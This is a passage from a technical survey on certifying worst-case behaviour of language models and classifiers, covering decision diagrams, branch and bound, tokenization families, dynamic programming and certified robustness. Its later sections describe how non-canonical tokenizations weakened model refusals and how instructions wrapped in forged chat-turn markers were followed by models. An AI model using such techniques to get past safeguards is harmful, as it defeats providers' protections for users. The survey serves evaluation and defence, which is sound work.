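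Bounds in published teaching examples vary similarly in tightness. In a five-variable problem from Nafar and colleagues, the optimum is 9 and a width-2 relaxed diagram gives a bound of 13. *Decision Diagram-Based Branch-and-Bound with Caching for Dominance and Suboptimality Detection* (Coppé, Gillard and Schaus, 2022) has an example with an optimum of 24, where width-3 diagrams give a lower bound of 21 and an upper bound of 26. Wider diagrams usually give tighter bounds, but Castro and colleagues report that each increase in width tends to improve the bound less than the one before.

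### Branch and bound on the nodes

Suppose the filter had scored the message only 10 points above its threshold. The upper bound of 11 would leave the question open, although the true worst case is still 9. A solver can then use branch and bound, splitting the family at nodes of the relaxed diagram. It chooses nodes whose states are still exact because no merge has affected them, and it chooses enough of them that every path passes through at least one.

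In the example, these can be the two nodes after the first decision, "none used" with 0 points and "one used" with 3. The longest path through "one used" is 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. That path breaks the limit, but no path through this node can reach 10, so the solver discards the node. The longest path through "none used" is 11, so the solver builds a new relaxed diagram that starts there. Because one decision is settled, merging begins one layer later, and the longest path is now 5 + 4 = 9. Both parts of the family are below 10, so no attack exists. This last path also obeys the limit, so 9 is the exact worst case.

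If the solver runs until no open nodes remain, the method is complete as well as sound, but it may run out of time or memory first. It also repeats a lot of work, because subproblems that start from different nodes often reach the same states. In their teaching example, Coppé and colleagues count 18 nodes in the exact diagram for one subproblem and 15 in the diagram for another, with 11 nodes in both. For each state it has explored, their solver caches the partial score that a new path must beat before the state is worth exploring again.

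*Peel-and-Bound* (Rudich, Cappart and Rousseau, 2022) reduces the repetition in another way. When its solver branches on a node, it cuts out the part of the existing relaxed diagram below that node and refines that part instead of building a new diagram.

### Results on scheduling and routing

Researchers have mostly tested these solvers on minimization problems. For these problems, a relaxed diagram gives a lower bound on the optimal value instead of an upper bound, and a restricted diagram finds a feasible solution, whose value is an upper bound.

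Coppé and colleagues compared their diagram solver with Gurobi, a leading commercial optimizer, and gave each 30 minutes per problem. They tested both on 540 lot-sizing problems, where the solver chooses what a machine makes in each period to meet demand with low storage and changeover costs. The diagram solver solved 454 of them with caching and 311 without it, while Gurobi solved 345. On delivery routes with time windows, Gurobi solved fewer problems than even the weakest version of the diagram solver. But when the task was to arrange departments in a row to minimize the traffic between them, Gurobi solved four more problems than the cached version and 12 more than the uncached one.

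Unfinished runs also matter for certification, because an evaluator whose search runs out of time has only the bound reached so far. On the lot-sizing problems, Gurobi's bounds were better, with gaps within 40% on every problem and within 20% on most. The diagram solver's gaps were much larger on the problems it didn't finish.

The gaps in the peel-and-bound experiments were also large. Rudich and colleagues used 41 standard problems in which the solver must find the order of a set of items that gives the lowest total, with some items required to come before others. With an hour for each problem and widths of 64 or 256, the solver proved the optimum for six problems, the largest of which had 27 items. Half of the problems finished with a gap of at most 42% at a width of 2,048 and at most 67% at a width of 64, compared with 79% for the best ordinary diagram-based branch and bound. In one 44-item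 problem, the best order found at width 64 had a total of 29,380, and the solver could prove only that no order had a total below 380, a bound so loose that it would certify almost nothing about a filter or a model.

These experiments deliberately left out many of the techniques that leading solvers use, so they understate what diagrams can do. In the follow-up, *Improved Peel-and-Bound*, Rudich, Cappart and Rousseau (2023) report closing 15 previously open routing problems with time windows from the standard test collections.

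### When the state stays small

Diagrams work well on these problems because different sequences of choices often lead to the same state. In the ordering problem, the state contains only the set of items placed so far and the last item placed. The orders A–B–C and B–A–C therefore share a node, and the solver keeps the one with the lower objective value. Coppé and colleagues expect caching to help for the same reason, when many partial solutions leave identical problems to solve.

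In the filter example, the number of substitutions was a sufficient state because each substitution had a fixed effect. If its effect also depended on whether the previous substitution had been made, the state would have to include the last choice, which would at most double the number of nodes. If each effect depended in a different way on every earlier choice, the state would have to be the full history. No two histories would share a node, so the diagram would be a tree with a separate branch for every member of the family.

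Cooper and Castro, in *Beyond Hand-Derived Inequalities*, a manuscript from July 2026, give an exact formula for how quickly this happens in one class of problems. The score is a polynomial in yes-or-no variables, so some terms multiply several choices together. If no term multiplies more than two, we can draw a graph with a line between each pair of choices that share a term. For the best order of decisions, the width of their diagram is

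$$2^{p},$$

where $p$ is the graph's pathwidth, a measure of how far it is from a simple chain. When each of 40 choices interacts only with its neighbours, $p = 1$ and two nodes per layer are enough. When every pair interacts, $p = 39$ and the widest layer has about 5.5 × 10¹¹ nodes, as many as in a full tree.

The formula describes a diagram that has to work for terms of any size, but a particular score may allow a simpler one. For example, if all the pairwise effects were equal, the total would depend only on how many choices were "yes", so a count would again be a sufficient state. A score with interactions can therefore be represented by a small diagram, but only if someone can find such a shortcut and prove that it works.

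Since one diagram for a whole problem would usually be too large, Cooper and Castro build small exact diagrams for groups of variables and use them to derive cuts, which are inequalities that every solution of the original problem satisfies but some solutions of the relaxation do not. They tested this on 45 image-restoration problems and 22 problems of designing binary sequences, with an hour for each. On the images, their best version closed the whole gap between the simple relaxation and the optimum before any branching, and it solved all 45 problems, compared with 40 for previously known cuts. On the sequences, the new cuts closed up to 92.4% of the gap, compared with 61% for the known cuts, but no version solved more than the 11 problems that the known cuts solved. Part of the difference may be that terms in the image problems link nearby pixels, while terms in the sequence problems can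 link distant positions.

One could in principle write a language model's score as a polynomial of this kind, since any function of $n$ yes-or-no choices can be written that way. But the polynomial may need as many as $2^n$ terms, and computing all the coefficients from the model's outputs would take $2^n$ evaluations, one for every prompt in the family, before the optimization began.

### Why attention defeats merging

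Most large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the model use information from all earlier tokens when it processes each token. The model computes a key vector and a value vector for each token. To process a later token, it compares that token's query vector with all the earlier keys to set weights, then uses those weights to average the earlier values.

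The state after a prefix, the part of the prompt chosen so far, therefore consists of the keys and values of all its tokens in all layers. For Llama-2-7B, a small open model, that is 262,144 numbers per token. Two prefixes can share a node in an exact diagram only if every possible ending would add the same amount to both. Changing one word changes its keys and values, and usually those of the tokens after it, so there is normally no reason to expect two prefixes to meet this condition. Even swapping two words generally changes the result, although it made no difference to the state in the ordering problem.

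A small decision diagram needs few distinct states, which is a much stronger requirement than a fixed size for each state. Recurrent networks, an older design, compress everything they have read into one vector of constant length, but a vector of thousands of decimal numbers is hardly ever exactly the same for two different texts.

For a transformer, the exact diagram becomes a full tree. If each of 20 words can take one of two synonyms, the tree has 1,048,576 complete paths, which take about 17 minutes to check at 1,000 prompts a second. With 40 such words, checking every path at the same rate would take 35 years. Reusing the stored keys and values of a common beginning already gives the savings of a tree. A decision diagram would save more only by also sharing endings, which attention prevents in nearly all cases.

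Restricted diagrams still work, because deleting prefixes requires no knowledge of how the model behaves. Keeping the most promising prefixes at each step is essentially beam search, a common way of generating text. It can find an attack, but like other heuristic searches it gives only a lower bound.

A relaxed diagram would have to merge prefixes that are not equivalent. To be sound, the merged node would need to give every ending a score at least as high as the model could produce for that ending from any of the merged prefixes. If the score is a probability, a value of 1 is always sound but proves nothing. A useful value would require bounding the model's output over a whole set of inputs. Merging prefixes whose keys and values are nearly the same does not remove this requirement, because small differences can grow in later layers. Without a proven limit on that growth, the longest path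 might score below the true worst case.

Once the evaluator has such an output bound, they can use it in ordinary branch and bound, without a diagram. A diagram could still help if the bound were a sum of one contribution per word. Its longest path would then give the exact maximum of that sum under rules such as "at most two substitutions", and the quality of the result would depend almost entirely on how closely the sum matched the model's output.

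None of the works discussed here uses a relaxed diagram to bound a full language model. In the problems they cover, a short formula gives each choice's contribution to the objective, and the merge rule, such as "keep the smaller count", takes a line or two to write.

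## What do decision diagrams add when one text can be tokenized in many ways?

A small decision diagram can exactly represent all the ways to split a fixed text into tokens, though it can't represent a transformer's score. These tokenizations look identical on a screen, but the model receives a different token sequence for each and may respond differently.

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Its vocabulary starts with single characters and grows by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the same merges in order of priority until no more apply, which produces the canonical tokenization. The shorter tokens stay in the vocabulary after each merge, so other sequences, called non-canonical tokenizations, usually spell the same text. *Adversarial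 Tokenization*, by Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, gives the example of "penguin", which the Llama 3 tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also tokens.

A text's canonical tokenization, the one the tokenizer produces, is not always the shortest. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thinging" into T, hing and ing, even though two tokens, Th and inging, would be enough. Models are trained almost entirely on canonical tokenizations, but non-canonical ones are far more numerous. The abstract of *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) can be tokenized in more than 10²⁶⁷ ways with Llama 2's vocabulary.

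### The diagram for a short word

Geh, Zhang and colleagues store all of these in one decision diagram. Each node is a position in the text, each arc is a token that spells the characters between two positions, and each path from start to end is one tokenization. Take the word "cat" with the space before it, written ␣cat, and suppose that every run of its characters is a token. A program can count the tokenizations by working backwards from the end:

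| Position | Tokens that can start here | Ways to finish |
|---|---|---|
| End | – | 1 |
| Before t | t | 1 |
| Before a | a, at | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Before c | c, ca, cat | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Start | ␣, ␣c, ␣ca, ␣cat | 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 |

In general, let $N(i)$ be the number of ways to finish from position $i$ of a text with $n$ characters. Then $N(n) = 1$ and

$$N(i) = \sum_{t} N(i + |t|),$$

where the sum covers every token $t$ that matches the text at position $i$, and $|t|$ is its length. The program uses each arc once, so the time grows in proportion to the number of arcs.

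The position is a sufficient state here because the ways to finish the tokenization depend only on the remaining characters, not on how the earlier ones were split. The diagram saves nothing for ␣cat, which has ten arcs and eight tokenizations, but a 20-character text under the same assumption has 210 arcs and 524,288 tokenizations.

For a text of $|x|$ characters and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the diagram has at most $|x| \cdot |V|$ arcs, but this bound is very loose. Only one string of each length starts at a given position, so if no two tokens spell the same string, a node has at most as many outgoing arcs as the longest token has characters. Gemma 2's longest token has 31 characters, while its vocabulary has about 256,000 entries.

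### Distance from the canonical version

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck extend the diagram to record how far each tokenization is from a reference, usually the canonical one. Their distance is the number of new tokens needed to get from the reference to the other tokenization, with deletions free. If the canonical version of ␣cat is a single token, the eight tokenizations are distributed like this:

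| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizations | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The program stacks several copies of the diagram in layers, numbered by how many new tokens a path may still use. An arc that belongs to the reference stays in its layer, and any other arc leads to the layer below. A path that starts in layer 3 and finishes in layer 0 contains exactly three new tokens. The layers raise the bound on the number of arcs to the order of $|x|^2 \cdot |V|$. In tests with the Llama 3 tokenizer, however, the layered diagrams had fewer than 1,600 arcs for texts of 20 characters.

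The counts also let a program sample tokenizations uniformly. At each node, it picks an arc with probability proportional to the number of ways to finish after taking that arc. From the start of ␣cat, it picks ␣ half the time, ␣c a quarter of the time, and ␣ca and ␣cat an eighth of the time each. Picking the four arcs equally often would return the single token ␣cat twice as often as it should. In the layered diagram, the same procedure samples uniformly at any chosen distance. This is useful because most tokenizations of a longer word are at intermediate distances from the canonical one, so a sample from the whole family would contain few that are close to it.

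Making deletions free is a compromise, because Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck know of no polynomial-time method for sampling uniformly at a given distance when insertions and deletions count equally. They suspect that this problem is NP-hard. Free deletions make the distance asymmetric, so splitting ␣cat into ␣ca and t counts as 2, while joining them again counts as 1.

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, used the unlayered diagram to test three models on six tasks in 27 languages. With tokenizations sampled uniformly, average performance fell relative to the canonical tokenization by about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Uniform sampling is sound for estimating these averages, but it can easily miss the worst tokenization.

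### Why the small diagram does not make optimization easy

A language model's probability for a token depends on all the earlier tokens, so a diagram that included these probabilities would again grow into a full tree. If each token had a score that was fixed or depended only on the previous token, a program could quickly find the best tokenization by computing a longest path through the diagram.

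Geh, Zhang and colleagues proved that reasoning over all the tokenizations of a text is hard in general. Deciding whether any tokenization has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete. Summing the probabilities of all tokenizations, which gives the model's probability for the text itself, is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the variable settings that satisfy a SAT formula.

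The proof turns a formula into a text. For each variable, the text contains the letters abc, which the vocabulary allows to be cut only into a and bc, for "true", or ab and c, for "false". After these, the text contains one d for each condition in the formula, and each d is always a token by itself. The model gives each d a probability of 0.9 if the earlier cuts satisfy its condition and a much lower probability otherwise. The threshold is set so that a tokenization passes only if it satisfies every condition, so finding one that passes solves the formula.

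With 40 variables and 100 conditions, the diagram for this text has only 260 arcs but about 1.1 trillion paths. Because the diagram is so compact, the difficulty comes entirely from the model's scores. The proof assumes that a language model can produce any pattern of next-token probabilities that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. It therefore covers models built to make the problem hard, and doesn't establish that the problem is hard for Llama or Gemma.

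An attacker would maximize a slightly different quantity, the probability of a particular reply given the tokenized prompt. The proof also covers this case if we drop the d's and let the model give the reply a high probability when the cuts satisfy the whole formula and a low one otherwise. Finding the worst-case tokenization would again solve the formula.

Branch and bound works better on one of the two problems than on the other. When the goal is to find the most probable tokenization, each further token multiplies the probability by at most 1, so the probability of a partial tokenization is an upper bound for all its completions. Geh, Zhang and colleagues used this bound to discard any partial tokenization less probable than the complete canonical one, but the search time still grew exponentially with the length of the text, and a one-hour limit soon cut searches short. They lengthened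 their test sentence a few words at a time, and the search always returned the canonical tokenization. This proves that the canonical tokenization is the most probable only for the lengths at which the search finished.

The canonical tokenization of a text, which is the one the tokenizer produces, can be less probable than another tokenization of the same text. Gemma's tokenizer splits "tongueless" (with a space before it) into ␣tong, uel and ess. This split has about 47% of the text's total probability, while the split into ␣tongue and less has about 52%. For "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenization has 0.04%, and one that moves a single letter to the next token has 99.5%.

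A partial tokenization gives no such bound for an attack score. The rest of the prompt can raise or lower the probability of the reply, so the search can't discard any partial tokenization without a separate bound on the model's output.

The choice of tokenization matters for safety. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck found that refusals weakened in three open models when prompts were tokenized in a non-canonical way. They searched greedily, so the highest score they found is only a lower bound on the worst case.

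### Re-encoding the input

A provider can avoid this search by decoding every incoming token sequence to text and encoding the text again. Vieira and colleagues write the operation as

$$\varphi(t) = \tau(\kappa(t)),$$

where $\kappa$ decodes tokens to text and $\tau$ is the tokenizer's usual encoding. Every tokenization $t$ of a text $x$ decodes to $x$, so $\varphi(t)$ is always $\tau(x)$. The family shrinks to one member, even if it started with 10²⁶⁷. No non-canonical tokenization of $x$ can reach the model, and the proof requires no knowledge of the model's weights. The evaluator still has to score the canonical version, which may itself be a successful attack. A provider who would rather not alter the input can compare $\varphi(t)$ with $t$ and reject the request if they differ.

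Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck describe re-encoding as a complete solution if the tokenizer is bijective, meaning that texts and token sequences match one to one. They add that most deployed tokenizers are not bijective, since different tokens can decode to the same string. In Gemma 2, for example, two tokens decode to the letter q. They count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

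These counts are less of a problem than they look, because the remedy does not require a bijective tokenizer, which would have no non-canonical tokenizations to remove. The argument above needs only an encoder that always returns the same tokens for the same text. If two tokens spell q, decoding turns both into q, and encoding q then returns the same one every time. Vieira and colleagues distinguish bijection from a weaker property, exactness, which requires $\kappa(\tau(x)) = x$ for every text and so ensures that re-encoding leaves the text unchanged.

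The counts also refer to pairs, and $k$ tokens that share one string make $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so about 790 tokens with the same decoded string would be enough to account for Llama 3's total. Fragments of characters are a likely source, because many characters take several bytes to store and some tokens contain only some of those bytes. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) explain in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that decoders replace these fragments with a standard replacement symbol, so different fragments look the same when decoded separately. Decoded together in the right order, they still form the correct character. Gemma's two tokens for q probably have another cause. Land and Bartolo (2024) found in *Fishing for Magikarp* that Gemma's vocabulary has spare single-byte tokens that duplicate ordinary characters and that its encoder never produces.

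Re-encoding can lose information when someone sends a broken sequence of fragments, because the model receives replacement symbols instead. These symbols are still in canonical form, so the guarantee holds for the altered text.

### Boundaries and control markers

The provider has to encode each continuous stretch of text as a whole. *TokTier* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 in which one request ends in "pipe" and the next adds "line". Encoding the parts separately gives two tokens, but encoding them together gives one token, "pipeline". A server that saves time by reusing the old tokens and encoding only the new text can therefore create non-canonical input by itself.

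The markers that separate turns in a chat should be left out when a server decodes a prompt and encodes it again. Otherwise, the server can't distinguish a real marker from user text that spells one. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested 256 deployed chat tokenizers and found that all of them could turn such text into real markers. The usual remedy, a setting that makes the tokenizer treat markers as ordinary text, still left 56.6% of them vulnerable. The design of the paper's own encoder for message content guarantees that no text can become a marker's token, and none of the 16,415 altered marker strings tested did.

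This is also absence by construction, but Yang and colleagues' attack results show how narrow such a guarantee can be. They planted instructions in text that five models were processing. When the instruction was wrapped in a forged user turn and the system message contained only a basic task description, the models followed it 99.9% of the time with ordinary tokenization and 92.8% with the new encoder. For forged system messages, the success rate rose from 46.9% with ordinary tokenization to 68.0% with the new encoder. The encoder had removed every forged marker, but the text that spelled the marker remained and could still influence the model.

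### Inputs that bypass re-encoding

A model's own output can be non-canonical, and agents reread their earlier output at each step. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) decoded and re-encoded responses sampled from four models. Up to 5.2% of the responses changed, but at most 0.08% of the tokens did. Some training systems, including *ProRL Agent* (2026), keep the original tokens because re-encoding would make the trainer learn from a sequence the model didn't produce. A guarantee about canonical inputs doesn't cover these systems. One possible fix, from Vieira and colleagues, is to give zero probability to any next token that would make the output non-canonical.

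Re-encoding also can't protect an open model from the person running it, who can remove that step and supply any tokens. Training on varied tokenizations may help. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it makes models more robust. An existing sampling method, which splits tokens at random but favours some tokenizations and never produces others, worked well against random tokenizations. It did significantly worse than uniform sampling against tokenizations chosen by an adversarial search. That search was greedy too, so even the result for uniform sampling doesn't rule out a successful attack.

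## When does dynamic programming find the exact worst case?

As with tokenizations, finding the worst text in a family is easy when the attack score is a sum of terms that each depend only on neighbouring words. Dynamic programming finds that text by solving smaller problems and storing their answers.

Write the attack score of a text $w_1, \dots, w_n$ as

$$f = \sum_{i=2}^{n} s(w_{i-1}, w_i),$$

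where $s(v, w)$ is the amount that the word $v$ followed by $w$ adds. Let $\text{best}(i, w)$ be the highest score of any choice of the first $i$ words that ends in $w$. Some word $v$ must come just before $w$, so

$$\text{best}(i, w) = \max_{v} \left[ \text{best}(i-1, v) + s(v, w) \right],$$

starting from $\text{best}(1, w) = 0$. The worst case is the largest value of $\text{best}(n, w)$. If the program records which $v$ gave the maximum at each step, it can also recover the text.

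Suppose the first word is A or B, the second is C or D, and the third is E or F, with these pair scores:

| Pair | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | C–E | C–F | D–E | D–F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The highest-scoring opening that ends in C is A–C, with 3 points, and the highest-scoring one that ends in D is B–D, with 2. The program can discard A–D because B–D has more points and any third word would add the same amount to both. It keeps B–D even though A–C scores more, because a third word can add a different amount after D than after C. The highest-scoring text ending in E then has 4 points and the highest-scoring one ending in F has 7, so the worst case is B–D–F.

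With 20 words and five options for each, there are about 9.5 × 10¹³ texts, and scoring them all at 1,000 a second would take 3,000 years. The recurrence needs only 19 × 25 = 475 pair scores. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 10⁹⁰ ways to fill 20 positions, but the recurrence would find the worst case with about 19 billion additions, which would take an ordinary computer minutes.

If the score depends on three neighbouring words at a time, the program has to store the last two, and the number of evaluations rises from 475 to 18 × 125 = 2,250. Each word added to the group multiplies the work by about five. If the score depends on all 20 words at once, the program has to enumerate every text.

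### Limits on edits, cost and grammar

In the language of decision diagrams, the state here is the last word, and rules about which texts belong to the family add to it. If the family allows at most three changes to an original text, the program also records the number $j$ of changes so far, as in the filter example:

$$\text{best}(i, w, j) = \max_{v} \left[ \text{best}(i-1, v, j - c_i(w)) + s(v, w) \right].$$

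Here $c_i(w)$ is 0 if $w$ is the original word at position $i$ and 1 otherwise. Since $j$ can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, the program does at most 1,900 additions, four times as many as before, and uses the same 475 pair scores.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) uses a count of this kind to check a neural network against synonym substitutions. The method first finds a linear function of the words that never exceeds the network's output. It then computes that function's exact minimum over all texts with at most a given number of substitutions, which gives a lower bound on the network's output for those texts. Because each word contributes separately to the linear function, ranking the substitutions by their effect would give the same minimum. The recurrence becomes necessary when neighbouring words interact.

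A limit on total cost is harder to handle, because the program may have to distinguish a huge number of partial totals. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) addresses this problem by looking for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a spam message past a filter that adds up one contribution per feature. The problem is NP-hard, but the paper makes it manageable by rounding the contributions to multiples of a fixed step. The program then finds the lowest cost of reducing the score by each possible number of steps. With 100 features that can each take five values, a reduction of 6 points in steps of 0.01 takes at most about 600 × 500 = 300,000 operations. Each further decimal place multiplies the number of operations by ten.

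The direction of rounding matters if the result must serve as a proof. Rounding every reduction up and the required total down makes attacks look easier than they are, so no real attack can have a lower cost than the computed one. Rounding the other way gives a real attack, but perhaps not the one with the lowest cost.

Sometimes a message can be proved safe without a search. Dalvi and colleagues point out that no combination of changes can lower the score by more per unit of cost than the most efficient single change does. If no single change lowers the score by more than 2 points per unit of cost, an attacker with a budget of 5 can't lower it by more than 10, so a message 12 points above the filter's threshold is safe.

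To enforce a grammar, the program can use a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each word. A rule that a text must contain exactly one negation needs three states: none so far, one, and more than one. The work grows at most in proportion to the number of states. Nested structures such as matched brackets can require an unlimited number of states, so the program instead finds the best score for each type of phrase over each stretch of text. It also records the stretch's first and last words so it can add the right pair score when joining two stretches.

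### Which models have a small enough state?

| Attack score | What the program must remember | Exact and fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of one weight per word | Nothing | Yes |
| The same, with a limit on total cost | Rounded total so far | Yes, up to rounding |
| Sum over groups of $k$ neighbouring words ($k$-gram model) | Last $k-1$ words | Yes, if $k$ is small |
| Deterministic automaton with a weight on each step | Current state | Yes |
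| Hidden Markov model: probability of a text and one state sequence | Current hidden state | Yes |
| Hidden Markov model: probability of a text | A probability for every hidden state | Not in general |
| Recurrent network | The full state vector | Not in general |
| Transformer | Keys and values of every token | Not in general |

A hidden Markov model generates text by moving through a sequence of hidden states and producing one token from each. Let $\pi(z)$ be the probability of starting in state $z$, $a(v, z)$ the probability of moving from state $v$ to state $z$, and $b(z, w)$ the probability of producing token $w$ in state $z$. In this notation, the joint probability that *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) gives for the tokens $x$ and the states $z$ is

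$$p(x, z) = \pi(z_1) \prod_{t=2}^{n} a(z_{t-1}, z_t) \prod_{t=1}^{n} b(z_t, x_t).$$

The logarithm of this product is a sum of terms that each involve at most two neighbouring states, so the recurrence finds the most probable combination of text and state sequence. But several state sequences can produce the same text, and the text's probability is the sum over all of them. If one sequence has probability 0.4 and produces text A, while two others have probability 0.3 each and both produce text B, the recurrence returns A even though B has probability 0.6. Lyngsø and Pedersen proved in *Complexity of Comparing Hidden Markov Models* (2001) that finding the most probable text is NP-hard, and so is approximating its probability within any constant factor.

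Dynamic programming can still bound the answer. The best single sequence gives a lower bound of 0.4. The program can compute an upper bound by picking the best token separately for each hidden state, even though a real text has only one token at each position. In this example that bound is 1.0, which is sound but useless. A deterministic automaton avoids this problem because each text follows exactly one path.

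Recurrent networks are harder still. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studies a simple type with one layer and exact arithmetic. It proves that no algorithm can find the most probable text for every such network if texts can have any length. A red-teaming family is finite, so enumeration always ends, but even with a polynomial limit on length the problem is NP-complete. The paper also shows how one artificial neuron can store a whole text as a single number by multiplying its value at each step by one more than the size of the alphabet, then adding the code of the new symbol. No two texts then share a state, so the dynamic program can never discard an opening.

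### How ARC bounds every reachable state

A network used as a text classifier may give a score only at the end of the text, so a program can't rank openings by score. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) handles this by keeping information about every opening. An LSTM is a recurrent network that updates a vector, its hidden state, after each word. The paper's method, ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification), proves that an LSTM's classification stays the same under every permitted change to a text.

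For each position in the original text and each number of edits so far, ARC stores a set that contains every hidden state the LSTM could have reached. For example, if one word has been deleted from the opening "to the", either "to" or "the" remains, so two states are possible. ARC builds each set from earlier ones, either by reading the next word unchanged or by applying an edit, which adds one to the edit count.

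These sets would soon become enormous if stored exactly, so ARC keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each number in the state. If some openings give values from 1 to 2 and others from 10 to 12, the stored range is 1 to 12, which includes values such as 5 that no opening produces. ARC then uses interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with ranges, to follow these bounds through the network to the final score. If every score in the final range gives the correct label, no permitted edit can change the classification. The bound is sound because ARC never leaves out a reachable state, but including unreachable states can make it too loose to prove anything.

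ARC saves work by using a small number of sets. If the family allows up to two duplicated words and two synonyms, there are nine combinations of edit counts, so ARC uses nine sets per position in the original text, however many texts they represent. With fixed edit limits, the work grows in proportion to the text's length. The dynamic program in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis* is the special case in which substitution is the only edit.

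Zhang and colleagues tested ARC on three collections of film reviews: IMDB, with full reviews, and SST and SST2, with single sentences. The edits were deleting a common word such as "the", duplicating a word and substituting a synonym. These are the results for an LSTM on SST2, with up to two edits of each type:

| Permitted edits | Training | Accuracy on original texts | Correct on every variant | Certified by ARC |
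|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6% | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| Deletions and synonyms | With ARC | 82.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Duplications and synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6% | 55.1% | 0.5% |
| Duplications and synonyms | With ARC | 80.2% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| Deletions and duplications | Ordinary | 84.6% | 65.2% | 1.2% |
| Deletions and duplications | With ARC | 82.6% | 74.6% | 69.4% |

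The fourth column comes from full enumeration, so it shows how much robustness the bound fails to certify. On an ordinarily trained network, ARC certified almost none of the classifications, although most were robust. Training with ARC penalizes wide ranges, which makes the network more robust and easier to certify. An evaluator who receives a finished model can't assume its developer trained it this way.

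A robust model can still have a low certification rate. On IMDB, with up to two synonym substitutions, a network trained by another method, ASCC, classified 80.8% of reviews correctly under every variant, but ARC certified none of them. The ARC-trained network was slightly less robust, at 78.2%, yet ARC certified 71.0%. Tighter bounds can raise the certification rate. On 100 sentences with up to three substitutions, an older tool, POPQORN, certified 28% for an ordinarily trained network, against 5% for ARC, but it took nearly 13 minutes per sentence, compared with 0.17 seconds for ARC.

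When Zhang and colleagues raised the limits from one duplication and one synonym to five of each, the share of sentences that ARC certified fell from 63.7% to 41.7%. The largest family in the test set grew to about 10¹⁰ variants, too many to enumerate. The networks were still correct on 67.6% of sentences after a gradient-guided attack, so the share that is truly robust lies between 41.7% and 67.6%. Certifying the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average on one graphics processor. The hidden states in these networks held at most a few hundred numbers, far fewer than a large language model stores for a single token.

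ARC developed from A3T, which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) presented in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*. A3T introduced the language that ARC uses to define families of edits. During training, A3T searched for harmful examples of some edits and bounded the effect of others. Search underestimates the worst case and bounding overestimates it, so the combination gives no certificate. On SST2, with up to two deletions, duplications and synonyms, A3T raised the share of sentences classified correctly under every variant, measured by enumeration, from 42.4% to 59.8%, but accuracy on the original sentences fell from 82.4% to 77.7%.

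### Why pseudo-dynamic programming finds only attacks

Some methods resemble dynamic programming but discard partial solutions that could still lead to the worst case. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) call one such method pseudo-dynamic programming in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. At each step, it chooses a position in the text, tries every synonym there in each text it has kept, and keeps only the $K$ texts that most mislead the classifier. Yang and colleagues state that, as a result, the method is not guaranteed to find the best attack.

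Like a restricted decision diagram, pseudo-dynamic programming can discard the start of the best text, because it compares texts in different states. The exact recurrence discards an opening only when another one in the same state is at least as good. In the earlier example, a program that kept only the highest-scoring opening, A–C, would end with 4 points instead of 7.

It is still a strong attack. Against BERT, a transformer from 2018, it changed the classification of 89.9% of 1,000 film reviews, replacing an average of only 4.5 words in reviews that average 215. Two earlier attacks succeeded on 87.1% and 71.4%. Each success proves that the classifier can't withstand that many substitutions. The remaining 10.1% of reviews may or may not be safe.

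Yang and colleagues used a separate program to prove safety by testing every combination up to a fixed number of substitutions. Of 200 reviews, 61.5% withstood any three substitutions. A successful proof took an average of 3 seconds for one substitution, 4 minutes for two and 1 hour 47 minutes for three. They did not report results for four because these would have taken too long.

### Can an exact solution on a simpler model carry over?

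Another approach is to solve the problem exactly on a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the language model. The surrogate is usually a hidden Markov model. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) fits one to text sampled from a language model, and *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the fitted model as a white-box approximation.

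On such a surrogate, some questions that are intractable for a transformer become easy. A prompt $x$ can affect the reply $y$ only through the hidden state $z$ at the start of the reply, so

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z) \le \max_{z} p(y \mid z).$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the probability that the surrogate produces a chosen opening after any prompt, of any length. Computing it takes one calculation per hidden state. If the bound is below the threshold, no prompt can make the surrogate produce that opening with the required probability, but a prompt might still make the language model do so.

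To draw a conclusion about the language model, the evaluator needs a limit on the surrogate's error. Let $f$ be the real attack score and $g$ the surrogate's, and suppose that $|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon$ for every prompt in the family. Then

$$\max_x f(x) \le \max_x g(x) + \varepsilon.$$

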